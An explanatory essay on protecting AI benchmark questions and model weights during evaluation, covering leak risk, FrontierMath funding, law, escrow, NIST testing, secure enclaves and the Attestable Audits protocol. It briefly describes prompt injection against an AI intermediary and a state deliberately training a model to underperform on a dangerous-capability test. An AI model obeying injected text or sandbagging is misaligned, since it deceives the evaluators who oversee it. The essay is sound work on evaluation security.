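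This protects the private set well, but a company that will not submit its weights cannot take that test, so the most closely guarded questions cannot be used to test most proprietary frontier models. The private set also becomes less secret with repeated use. In its 2024 technical report, ARC Prize estimated that contests had returned about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks of the first version, and acknowledged that each score revealed a little about them.

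MLCommons, an industry consortium, does something similar with AILuminate, a test of how chatbots respond to hazardous requests. The first version had about 12,000 practice prompts and about 12,000 hidden prompts for the official grade. MLCommons also has a reserve set that it has not yet shown to any model. The practice prompts let developers learn what the test is like without seeing the hidden ones, but they also make it easier to train for the test.

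A simple calculation shows why exposure needs rationing. Let q be the chance that one run through an API leaves a copy of the questions that someone later trains on. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one such leak after n runs is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Nobody knows the true value of q, so this example uses 5%. If the evaluator tests one model from each of five developers once a year, the chance of a leak is 23% after one year and 40% after two. If it tests four versions from each developer every year, the chance reaches 64% in the first year. The runs are not really independent, since a developer that keeps logs once will probably do so every time, but the risk still grows with each new developer that sees the questions.

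The evaluator could instead divide its 1,000 questions into five sets of 200 and give each developer a different one. A leak at one company would leave the other 800 questions safe, but scores would be less precise. For a model that answers 60% correctly, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) rises from about 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 questions to 3.5 with 200. Comparisons between developers would also be less reliable, because one set may happen to be harder than another.

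A reserve set can help to detect a leak. Say the evaluator uses 800 questions every year and holds back 200 similar ones. If a model later does much better on the old questions than on the reserve, it has probably seen some of the old ones. The standard error of the difference, at 60% accuracy, is

√(0.24 / 800 + 0.24 / 200) ≈ 3.9 percentage points.

A leak of 10% of the old questions, as in the earlier example, would raise the score on them by only 3.5 points, which the evaluator could not distinguish from chance. If all 800 had leaked, the gap would be about 35 points, and the evaluator would easily notice. The check also uses up the 200 reserve questions, because sending them through the API leaves them as exposed as the rest.

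### FrontierMath and who paid for it

Rationing only works if the evaluator owns its questions. Epoch AI, a research group, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems, some of which would take a specialist days. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of them, compared with no more than about 2% for any earlier model. At the same time, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about that support.

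After a pseudonymous complaint on the forum LessWrong in January 2025, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, confirmed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to much of it, including solutions. He said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement. OpenAI's agreement not to train on the problems, by contrast, was only verbal.

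There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a company can benefit from having a test without training on it, for example by using it to choose among versions of a model. Outsiders could not rule this out, and for the first two months most of them did not know that OpenAI had the problems.

Epoch then reported that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch prepared a holdout set of about 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. This protection is fairly modest, since a company with the questions can pay mathematicians to solve them. Epoch kept 20 of the 50 problems in a later, harder set entirely to itself. Besiroglu conceded that Epoch should have pushed harder for openness, and promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part.

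The public release of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This is not evidence of cheating either, because OpenAI's earlier result may have used more computation, Epoch used a different selection of problems, and the released model was different from the one OpenAI tested in December.

### Bargaining power and the law

Epoch's contract is unsurprising while outside testing is voluntary and the developer has most of the bargaining power. An evaluator may need early access, a large amount of free computation and an exemption from the rules for closing suspicious accounts, all of which only the developer can grant. If the evaluator also demands the right to inspect the server logs, the developer can find a less demanding evaluator or do without one. Evaluators have more bargaining power when their benchmark, like ARC-AGI, is famous enough that developers want to announce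 a score on it.

Laws could give evaluators a stronger position, but existing rules mainly cover whether outside testing happens and include little on keeping the test secret. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to use independent outside evaluators before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

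The signatories also agree to give some outside evaluators free access after release, and not to train on the inputs or outputs of those tests without the evaluators' permission. This protects against contamination at no cost to the evaluator, but the developer can still see the questions. The signatories may also store and analyse the results to assess and reduce risks. Evaluators have no better way to check the promise not to train than to check a promise of zero data retention. The AI Act itself is more explicit about developers' secrets, and requires the authorities that enforce it to protect companies' trade secrets, including source code.

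California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in testing a new model. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by reporting that. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, follows the California law closely. Neither law gives evaluators a right to keep their questions from the developer. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

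A law requiring outside testing would let evaluators ask for better terms, but it would not hide the questions from the developer. The developer could comply by giving the evaluator access to its ordinary API, with the same promise to delete the prompts, which would be just as hard to check. To protect the test, the law would also have to forbid the developer from reading the prompts and give someone the means to verify that it hadn't read them.

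## Escrow: a third party that holds both secrets

A developer and an evaluator who don't trust each other can leave the model and the test with a third party they both trust. In ordinary escrow, a buyer leaves money with an agent, who pays the seller once the goods arrive. Software companies do something similar with source code, which the agent gives to a customer if the company goes out of business. In an evaluation, the agent would put the model and the test on the same computer, run the test and release only the result.

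Bucknall and colleagues point out that escrow needs no new technology. The obstacles are political, because the developer has to give up some control over the evaluation and both sides have to believe that the third party is honest and unbiased.

### The procedure step by step

Suppose the evaluator with 1,000 secret questions and the developer with a secret model agree on an escrow agent. Before either hands anything over, all three sign terms that fix the model version, the number of runs, the form of the result and who will receive it.

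The developer then encrypts the weights and the inference code and delivers them. It must now trust everyone at the agent who can decrypt the files, as well as the agent's defences against theft. A mistake here would do more harm than at any other step, because the developer cannot recall a stolen copy. The evaluator, meanwhile, worries about whether the developer has deposited the same model that it sells. To check, the agent can send harmless prompts to both the deposited copy and the public service and compare the responses. A close match is good evidence that the models are the same, though the developer could still change the public version later.

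Next, the evaluator delivers its questions and scoring rule to the same people, and has to trust them too. If they leak the questions, the evaluator may never find out. If it does, it has to write new ones, which may take months. An escrow agent that depends on developers for its fees would have a motive to let them see the questions.

The agent loads both deposits onto a computer with no network connection and starts the test. Either side's software could then leak the other side's secret. The inference code could save the prompts in a hidden file, or the evaluator's test program could copy pieces of the weights into its results. The agent therefore has to control everything the programs write and erase the machine afterwards. Carelessness in these steps could expose either party's secret, even if everyone at the agent is honest.

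When the run ends, the agent releases what the parties agreed on, such as a total score of 612 out of 1,000. Neither party can repeat the run to check the score, so both have to trust the agent to run the test correctly as well as to keep their secrets. A wrong score could make the developer lose customers or lead the evaluator to vouch for a dangerous model.

Finally, the agent destroys the deposits or returns them. Nobody can prove that no copy remains, but the agent can let both parties watch it shred the disks. Keeping the model longer lets the agent repeat the test if somebody finds an error, but also gives a thief more time to steal it.

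### Tests that already run this way

NIST, the US standards agency, has tested face recognition software in roughly this way for years. Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), a vendor submits its software as a pre-compiled library (machine code without the readable source). The vendor encrypts the file to keep it private and signs it to prove where it came from. NIST promises to protect the software as it protects its own confidential information, to use it only for the agreed test and for correcting errors, and not to share it without written permission.

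The vendors never receive the test images. These include visa photos and police mugshots, and also pictures of exploited children, which a vendor could not legally possess in most countries. To keep the software from misusing the images, NIST forbids it to adapt to them and normally forbids it to use anything on the machine except main memory (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*). If NIST catches the software trying to contact a server, NIST stops all tests for that vendor, deletes the vendor's reports and may disclose the violation. NIST accepts a new version from each vendor only once every four months, partly to limit how fast vendors can tune their software to the test.

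Before the real test, NIST also checks that it is running the software correctly by processing a few validation images and comparing the output with what the vendor got on its own computers. After the test, NIST publishes the results under the vendor's name. A vendor can withdraw only until NIST receives the software, so it cannot pull out after a bad score. The programme now has two parts with new names but the same procedures. Biometric Update reports that NIST released its latest results on matching pairs of faces in September 2026.

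NIST's test is the best precedent for escrow, but NIST owns the images as well as running the test, so vendors are trusting the evaluator rather than a third party. Compiled code is hard to read but easy to copy, so a vendor has to rely on NIST's promise and reputation. The vendor also agrees not to file any test-related claim against the US government. A newer contract for fingerprint software, NIST's *Agreement to Participate in Friction Ridge Image and Features Technology Evaluation* (2025), also lets the agency use submissions in its other studies of forensic algorithms. A frontier developer would probably refuse both terms.

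Kaggle, a Google-owned site that hosts machine learning contests, is closer to a neutral agent, since the organisers supply the test and the entrants supply the models. According to Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard*, entrants in Kaggle's code competitions see only some examples of the test data, and Kaggle swaps in the real test once they submit their programs. DrivenData, which runs similar contests, also has entrants upload a model to run on data they cannot access. In DrivenData's *Code submission format* for a contest with audio clips, logging is on for trial runs and off for full ones. Otherwise a program could print the hidden clips' contents into its log.

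The ARC Prize contest runs on Kaggle too. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries in 2025, and that the best scored 24% on the private tasks at $0.20 per task. Running the programs offline protects the tasks, but the contest doesn't keep the entries secret, and ARC Prize requires entrants to publish their solutions before they receive official private scores.

In medicine, models are often sent to hospitals for testing because the patient data cannot leave. MedPerf, a platform from the consortium MLCommons, lets a hospital download a model, run it on its own patients' scans and send back only the scores. In 2022, researchers used it to test 41 brain tumour models at 32 sites. The scans are well protected because they stay on the hospital's computers. But the hospital then has a working copy of the model, and the model's owner relies mainly on the hospital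 to keep it from spreading.

Each of these schemes protects the test better than the model, which is acceptable when the model is small, fairly cheap or about to become public anyway.

### Why frontier models are harder

The host for a face recognition test needs only ordinary servers. A frontier model needs many specialised chips just to hold its weights. If a model has P parameters, each takes up b bytes, and each chip has m bytes of memory, the number of chips required is at least

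P × b / m.

Developers rarely publish the size of their models, but a model with a trillion parameters at 2 bytes each would take up 2 terabytes. The agent would need at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to store it, and more memory to run it. The agent would also need the right type of chip. Google runs its Gemini models on chips of its own design, so an agent with only Nvidia hardware would have to ask Google to adapt its inference code, and the adapted version might not behave in exactly the same way.

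The file is much easier to steal than to run. Two terabytes fit on a portable drive that costs a few hundred dollars or less.

The developer would also have to deposit more than the model's weights. Customers use the model with its safety filters, search tools and sampling procedures, and testing it without them could give a different score. Some tests need the open internet, which an isolated computer doesn't have. And the developer would have to deposit everything again for each new version, perhaps with several agents in different countries.

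The agent's security would need to be about as good as the developer's, since a thief would attack whichever was weaker. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, tried to work out what such security involves. A taskforce at RUSI, a British defence think tank, produced the framework in consultation with 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators and cybersecurity. The framework rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of security failure. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access. The table shows the ratings that matter most for escrow.

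| What the outsider can access | Theft of the model | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses only | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| The model's internals, including weights | High | High | Medium | Not rated |
| The computers that run the model | Medium | Medium | High | High |

An ordinary evaluator has only the access in the top row, while an escrow agent has the access in the other two rows and so would face all four dangers at a high level. The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and there are few public incidents to check them against. But one of their examples is very close to escrow. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

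To reduce these risks, Hurel and colleagues recommend "no-export" environments, from which nobody can copy files, along with security screening of staff, credentials that expire automatically and a contractual duty to destroy data. They also recommend assessing an evaluator's security before giving it any access. An escrow agent could adopt all of these measures.

But the framework, which received some form of support from Google, is mainly about protecting developers. It also recommends that the parties log and review evaluation sessions and that the developer look for suspicious patterns in the evaluator's queries. If the developer does this itself, it will see the test questions. Escrow has an advantage here because a neutral agent could do the reviewing instead and report only violations.

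### Who could be the agent

Government institutes are the obvious candidates to hold both secrets. They already test frontier models, and the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. A government can also screen its staff and prosecute those who leak. But a developer may not want to give its most valuable property to a body that could later regulate it, or to a foreign state that might use the model for its own purposes. Openness laws can also be a problem. In its face recognition agreement, NIST warns vendors that federal rules may force it to disclose some unpublished test data. RUSI's framework offers little guidance here because it leaves out government evaluators.

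A classified site offers the strongest protection for the test. *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (Axios, 2024) reported that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, had been testing Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024. The agency wanted to know whether people could use the model to get dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment.

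Anthropic could hardly have written this test itself, because the people who know which answers are dangerous are not allowed to tell a private company why. The same secrecy limits what the testers can report. After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy or medicine. According to Anthropic, the list was classified at a level low enough for its staff to read. They used it to build a classifier that was right 96% of the time in Anthropic's preliminary tests. Anthropic therefore learned enough to improve its safeguards without seeing the secrets behind the list. Very few evaluators could get into a classified site, and it would be a poor choice for any that want to publish and explain their scores.

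A nonprofit could be more acceptable to companies and governments that distrust each other, but its weak points are money and security. For example, the ARC Prize Foundation takes donations from AI labs and others, and handles the conflict of interest by publishing its donors' names and giving them no privileged access to its hidden tests. That policy is sensible for protecting puzzles, but guarding model weights against foreign intelligence services would cost far more, and no nonprofit of that size could compensate a developer for a stolen model.

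The developer could instead provide a secure room on its own premises, where the evaluator's staff run the test on a disconnected machine. Lawyers in patent disputes inspect source code in rooms like this. The weights stay on the developer's premises, and the developer already has the chips. But the evaluator has to enter its questions into a computer that the developer built. Bucknall and colleagues make this objection to several proposals for deeper access that keep the model on the developer's servers. The evaluator could bring a technician to examine the machine and take the disks away afterwards, but only a very skilled technician could rule out a hidden recorder.

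For tests of the most dangerous abilities, a government site is probably the best of these hosts, because the questions may already be state secrets. For ordinary benchmarks, none of the four hosts appeals to both sides. This is the main reason for the interest in enclaves, which would replace the trusted host.

According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), its Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026 to study evaluations in which the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential. They will use OpenMined's software, including PySyft. NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards. The agreement doesn't set up an escrow service or commit any developer to take part.

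### An AI model or a sealed device as the intermediary

Some researchers propose replacing the agent's staff with an AI model. Both parties agree on an open-weight model, which each can examine, and on its instructions. The model then reads both sides' private material and reports only what the instructions allow, such as a single yes or no. This would suit questions that call for judgement. For example, the model could read the evaluator's 1,000 prompts and tell the developer whether they all stay within the agreed limits. It could also search the developer's training data for reworded copies of the prompts.

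The main weakness is prompt injection, in which one party hides text in its material that the model mistakes for instructions. Since both parties have the same open-weight model, a cheating party can practise on its own copy until an attack works. The parties can make this harder by picking one of several models at random just before the run. They can also add an ordinary program that limits the output of each run to one bit, a yes or a no. That would stop a successful attacker from extracting the questions, but not from turning a no into a yes. The model still has to run on somebody's computer, so it can replace the escrow agent's judgement, but someone still has to hold the secrets.

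The other proposal, a device that both sides have inspected, comes from nuclear arms control. A country that dismantles warheads under a treaty may want to prove that a sealed container holds a real warhead. Radiation measurements could show this but would also reveal design secrets. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on instruments with an "information barrier", which take a detailed measurement but display only a red or green light. Britain and Norway later built one together.

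The country with the warhead has to be sure that the instrument doesn't keep the measurement, and the inspectors have to be sure that nobody has rigged the light. One solution is to build several identical instruments, choose one at random for the measurement and let the inspectors take others apart. The American-Russian project ended without the countries putting its system into use, even though the inspectors' method wasn't secret. An AI evaluation is harder in this respect because the device would have to hide the questions as well as the model.

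Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a device of this kind for agreements between states. They argue that a trusted inspector would be ideal, but that one accepted by all the major powers would be extremely difficult to find. Their "FlexHEG" would seal an AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going into or out of the chip. The second processor could certify, for instance, that a model scored below some limit on a test of dangerous abilities, without revealing the model. The design would be public so that every state could examine it. If somebody opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

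No such device exists yet. Petrie and colleagues are confident some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security. They also acknowledge that a state could deliberately train its model to do badly on the test, which a sealed case would not prevent. Every state would also have to trust the supply chain, since a factory could build in a flaw that isn't in the published design.

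The second processor might need new software every three months or so to fix security holes, and would block the chip if the owner didn't install it. Whoever approves those updates could also change what the device reveals. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the power to approve changes to the device's rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states voting together. The states would then still need to agree on whom to trust with the updates, much as they would have had to agree on an inspector.

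## How an enclave holds both secrets

An enclave encrypts its memory and can do much of an escrow agent's work, so a chip, rather than a person, protects the secrets. Cloud companies already rent out enclaves. Chip makers designed them to protect a customer from the company that owns the machine, but with a few additions, enclaves can also protect an evaluator and a developer from each other.

### The keys, the hashes and the signed report

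Trask and colleagues begin with two ways a dishonest cloud company could cheat a customer. It could read the customer's data, or it could run a different program from the one requested and return false results. Memory encryption prevents the company from reading the data, and a signed report reveals whether it ran a different program.

When a manufacturer such as Intel or AMD makes a processor, it burns secret numbers into the chip, different for each one. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key, which never leaves the chip, and a matching public key. It signs messages with the private key, and anyone who has the public key can check a signature but cannot forge one. The manufacturer publishes certificates confirming which public keys belong to its genuine chips, so that a dishonest operator cannot create a pair of keys on a laptop and pass them off as a chip's. If a chip's secret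 numbers leaked, or the manufacturer lost control of the keys it uses to sign certificates, customers could no longer tell a real enclave from a fake one.

The chip encrypts an enclave's memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. An operator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything it writes to disk, using keys that exist only in the protected memory.

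To show what software is running, the computer hashes it. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. The lowest layer of software hashes the next layer before starting it, that layer hashes the one above it, and so on through the operating system to the customer's program. A tampered layer cannot hide the change, because the layer below has already recorded its hash. The chip signs the list of hashes to produce an attestation report.

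Most enclaves for AI hold a whole virtual machine, which is an operating system with its programs that shares a physical server with others. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP work this way. Intel's older SGX protects a single program, which leaves less software to trust, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found TDX considerably easier to use for complex software. With TDX, the operating system is part of the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must all behave properly to keep the secrets. A standard operating system would be unsafe because, for example, if it allowed remote logins, an administrator could change the program after the chip had signed the report. The system therefore needs to have remote login, keyboard and screen disabled.

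Outsiders cannot inspect the lowest layers, such as the processor's built-in microcode. Trask and his co-authors accept this because customers already have to trust the manufacturer's certificates. The report also shows which version of these layers the chip is running, so a customer can refuse an outdated one.

### Adding a GPU

Large language models run far faster on graphics processors (GPUs) than on ordinary processors. But a GPU is a separate device with its own memory, so the weights and prompts have to leave the processor's enclave to reach it. Nvidia added support for enclaves in its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100.

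*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the processor and the GPU connect. The GPU has its own factory-installed key and starts only with firmware that Nvidia has signed. The GPU's driver, running inside the processor's enclave, then carries out a Diffie–Hellman exchange with the GPU. This method lets two devices agree on a secret key even if someone is listening to the line. From then on, the driver and the GPU encrypt the data they send each other.

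The GPU cannot read the processor's protected memory directly, so the driver places an encrypted copy of the data in ordinary memory, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it. The operator can see the encrypted copy but not understand it. Each message carries a tag that shows whether anyone has altered it. Both chips also count the messages, so an attacker cannot record one and resend it later.

In this mode, the GPU turns off the debugging tools and performance counters that could reveal what it is doing. According to Chrapek and colleagues, the H100 blocks outside access to a protected part of its memory but does not encrypt that memory. Nvidia aims to stop basic physical attacks, such as attaching a recorder to the connection between the chips, but not sophisticated ones.

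A customer now has to check both the processor and the GPU. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes a service that compares each chip's report with a list of approved values. The customer should release secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model's weights, only if both reports match.

### From one customer to two

An enclave is designed to stop everyone outside it from reading the data inside, including the person who rented it. The same protection therefore applies whether the outsider is the cloud company or a second customer.

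Trask and colleagues illustrate this with a classic cryptography puzzle, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with a public program that accepts two balances, outputs which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Both check the attestation report to confirm that the enclave is running this program, then send their balances. The one who started the enclave can turn it off, but has no other advantage.

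The evaluator with 1,000 secret questions and the developer with a secret model can do the same. They agree on a program that takes a test and a model, runs one on the other and releases only the score. When the enclave starts, it creates a new pair of keys and puts the public one in its attestation report. Each party checks the manufacturer's certificate, the signature and the hashes. If all of them are correct, the evaluator encrypts its questions and the developer encrypts its weights, both with the enclave's public key. Only the enclave has the private key needed to decrypt them.

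The program has no instruction to release the weights to the evaluator or the questions to the developer, so neither can get the other's secret. Both parties therefore have to know exactly what the program does. This is simple if they can read all of it, but harder if the developer's inference code or the evaluator's scoring method is also secret.

Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer would have to work together to break this arrangement from outside. That is reassuring if they are separate companies with reputations to protect, but less so for Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, where Amazon is both.

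*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the developer Anthropic, describes a similar design for ordinary customers. The program in the enclave is a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets, and the weights arrive as an encrypted file. A separate key service releases the decryption key only after checking the enclave's report. Using the cloud company's key service is most convenient, but an intruder who took over the developer's cloud account could change the rules for releasing the key and obtain it. The developer can instead run the service on its own machines or generate the key inside the enclave, but both take more engineering.

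Developers also have their own reasons to build such systems. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that strongly recommends enclaves for protecting the weights of dangerous models from hackers backed by powerful states. If developers adopt enclaves for this purpose, using them for outside tests should be much easier.

### Matching the hash to the source code

A hash identifies a program but does not reveal what it does. The parties can read the program's source code, but the enclave runs a version that a compiler has translated for the machine. Whoever runs the compiler could add a few lines that copy the questions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if any one party controls the compiling, the others have no assurance.

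The best solution is a reproducible build, which always turns the same source code into the same file. Ordinary builds often produce different files because they include details such as the time of day. The developer can prepare the program, and the evaluator can repeat the build on its own computer and compare the hashes. Every stage has to be reproducible, from compiling the program to packaging it for the enclave. An evaluator without the skills for this can ask someone else to do it, and one honest person who gets a different hash is enough to expose a substitution.

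The pilot with Google's Gemini model did not fully meet this standard. Google publishes the source code of the operating system used in the pilot, and outsiders have validated the process for building it, but they cannot reproduce the individual builds because these require Google's private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. The evaluator, AVERI, therefore relied partly on Google for evidence that Google could not read AVERI's prompts.

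Customers can now avoid part of this problem. Lugani and Narjala announced in *Verifiable, private AI* (June 2026) that Intel's verification service was generally available for Google's Confidential Space, the type of enclave used in the pilot. Intel is a good choice of verifier when it also makes the processor, because the parties have to trust it anyway.

The evaluator must also make sure that the report is new. Suppose the operator once extracted an enclave's private key through a flaw that no longer exists, and kept that enclave's report. If the operator showed the old report to the evaluator, the signature and hashes would be genuine. The evaluator would then encrypt its questions with that enclave's public key, and the operator could decrypt them.

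To prevent the operator from reusing an old report, the evaluator first sends the enclave a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The enclave includes the nonce in its report, and the chip then signs the report. An old report will have the wrong nonce, and the operator cannot change it without invalidating the signature. The developer sends its own nonce, so neither party has to rely on the other's check.

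### The Attestable Audits protocol

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) combined these parts into a complete protocol and built a prototype. They also wanted members of the public to be able to verify that a model they were using was the one an evaluator had tested. The protocol records its results in a transparency log, a public record that outsiders can check.

In the pseudocode below, ATTEST(x) produces a report, signed by the chip, that contains x and the hashes of the running software. LOCK(pk, k) encrypts a short key k with the public key pk, so that only the holder of the matching private key can recover it. The short key then encrypts the large file, which is much faster than encrypting the file with the public key. "Test" means the questions together with the code that runs and scores them.

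```
AUDIT
  boot the enclave from a public image
  pk, sk = new public and private key
  publish ATTEST(pk, developer's nonce, evaluator's nonce)

  the developer checks the report and sends
      LOCK(pk, k1) and ENCRYPT(k1, model)
  the evaluator checks the report and sends
      LOCK(pk, k2) and ENCRYPT(k2, test)

  recover k1 and k2 with sk
  decrypt the model and the test
  result = run the test on the model in a sandbox
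  add to the public log:
      result
      ATTEST(HASH(model), HASH(test), result)
  shut down
```

The sandbox, a closed-off area within the enclave, prevents the developer's code and the evaluator's code from interfering with the program that supervises the test. Without it, that program could sign a false result. Because the enclave has no permanent storage, shutting it down erases both secrets.

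The listings in the paper do not include nonces, and Schnabl and his co-authors acknowledge that a real system would need protection against old messages. The last ATTEST in their listing also omits the result, although they write that the report binds the result to the model and the test. This is probably a slip, but if a programmer copied it, anyone could attach a genuine report to a different score.

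With the two hashes in the log, the evaluator cannot swap questions later and pretend that the test was always the same, and the developer cannot claim the score for another model. Outsiders can't work out the questions or the weights from the hashes.

If a model is too large for the enclave, an optional step before the audit shrinks it by quantization, which stores each weight less precisely.

```
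PREPARE
  boot, create keys and publish a report, as in AUDIT
  the developer checks the report and sends the full model, encrypted
  small model = QUANTIZE(full model)
  add to the public log:
      ATTEST(HASH(full model), HASH(small model))
  return the small model to the developer, encrypted
  shut down
```

Because the log now shows that the small model came from the full one, the developer can submit the small model for the audit, offer customers the full one, and use the small model's score as an approximation of the full model's. The accuracy of this approximation depends on the model. Schnabl and colleagues compared versions of one model with weights stored at 8, 4 and 2 bits each. On the general knowledge test MMLU, the 8-bit version got 57.5% of its valid answers right and the 4-bit version 56.2%. The 2-bit version did worse, mostly because more of its answers were in the wrong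 format. The signed report proves where the small model came from, but not that it behaves like the full one. A developer that knew the method in advance could look for a model that happens to behave better after shrinking.

The final part of the protocol serves the audited model to users.

```
SERVE
  boot and create keys
  download the earlier reports from the public log
  publish ATTEST(pk, earlier reports)
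  the developer checks the report and sends the model, encrypted
  stop if HASH(model) does not match the log
  the user checks the report and sends a prompt, encrypted
  response = run the model on the prompt in a sandbox
  send to the user, encrypted:
      response
      ATTEST(HASH(model), prompt, response, result)
  shut down
```

This would catch a developer that submitted a cautious version of its model for testing and sold a different one. If the model gave a user dangerous advice, the user could show a regulator a signed record of the response along with the model's safety score. But the developer would have to run its public service in enclaves, which is a much bigger commitment than using one for a test.

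Both parties can also repeat the audit on chips from several manufacturers. A forger would then have to defeat all of them to produce a consistent false score. But each extra type of chip is another place from which the secrets could leak, and a flaw in any one type would be enough to expose them.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues ran their prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU. They used Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and compressed it to 4 bits per weight. They tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summaries and toxic responses. For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model on ordinary processors and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

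| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| GPU, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

Per token, the enclave cost about 2.2 times as much as the same number of ordinary cores (5.80 / 2.61) and about 48 times as much as the GPU (5.80 / 0.12). The paper's introduction gives the second ratio as 21.7, but that is the ratio for ordinary cores without an enclave (2.61 / 0.12).

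Little of this came from encryption, since the enclave was only about 10% slower than the same number of ordinary cores. The cost doubled mainly because Amazon's enclaves must share a machine with an ordinary system, so the researchers had to rent one with twice as many cores. The rest of the gap came from running a language model without a GPU.

Using an enclave does not seem to have changed the scores. The three versions without a GPU differed by up to 4 percentage points on MMLU, which chance could explain with 500 questions. The GPU version scored higher, probably because it ran the more precise model and could accept longer prompts.

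Even at these rates, a small test is affordable. If each of the evaluator's 1,000 questions took 300 tokens, the test would take 45 hours in the enclave and cost about $17. The GPU would finish in 25 minutes for less than 40 cents. A frontier model would be far too large and slow to run this way, so the relevant cost is that of an enclave that includes GPUs.

### How much a GPU enclave slows a model down

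Trask and colleagues put the overhead of their GPU enclave at less than 5%, citing a figure that Nvidia published in 2023. Researchers outside Nvidia have since measured the overhead themselves. Chrapek and colleagues rented an H100 from Microsoft and ran a model with 7 billion parameters. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested two models on the type of Google machine that the Gemini pilot used. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested the B200, from the generation after the H100. They work for Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in the results. Nvidia has also published new results for its B300.

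| Test | Hardware | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | 4.4–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 15.0% and 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | One B200 | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, adapted software | One B200 | Usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, adapted software | Four B200s | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, adapted software | Eight B200s | About 3% |
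| Nvidia | B300 system | 1–7.5% |

Throughput is the number of tokens the system produces per second. Wang and colleagues report larger gaps than the table does, 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divided the difference by the enclave's lower throughput. The table divides it by the ordinary throughput, as the other studies do. Users also waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token of a response.

Nvidia's headline claims 98% of normal performance, but its enclave reached that level in only 2 of the 14 settings it tested.

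The wide range of results is mostly due to software. A processor gives a GPU its work in many small batches of instructions, and Asad and Grunseid found that each one takes about 12 microseconds longer to send in an enclave. If generating the next token requires n of these batches, the delay is roughly

n × 12 microseconds.

One popular program for running language models sent about 185 per step, which predicts a delay of 2.2 milliseconds. The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, on a step that normally takes 4.51. In a test program, Asad and Grunseid cut the enclave's overhead from 141% to 4% by packing all the instructions for a step into one batch.

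A second delay occurs when the GPU sends each new token back to the processor. Normally the GPU starts on the next token during this transfer, but in an enclave it has to wait for the encrypted transfer to finish. This wait caused most of the 34–39% loss with standard software, and moving the transfer into the background nearly eliminated it. Either delay might also explain why Wang and colleagues found a larger loss than Chrapek and colleagues on the same kind of GPU, but neither group measured this directly.

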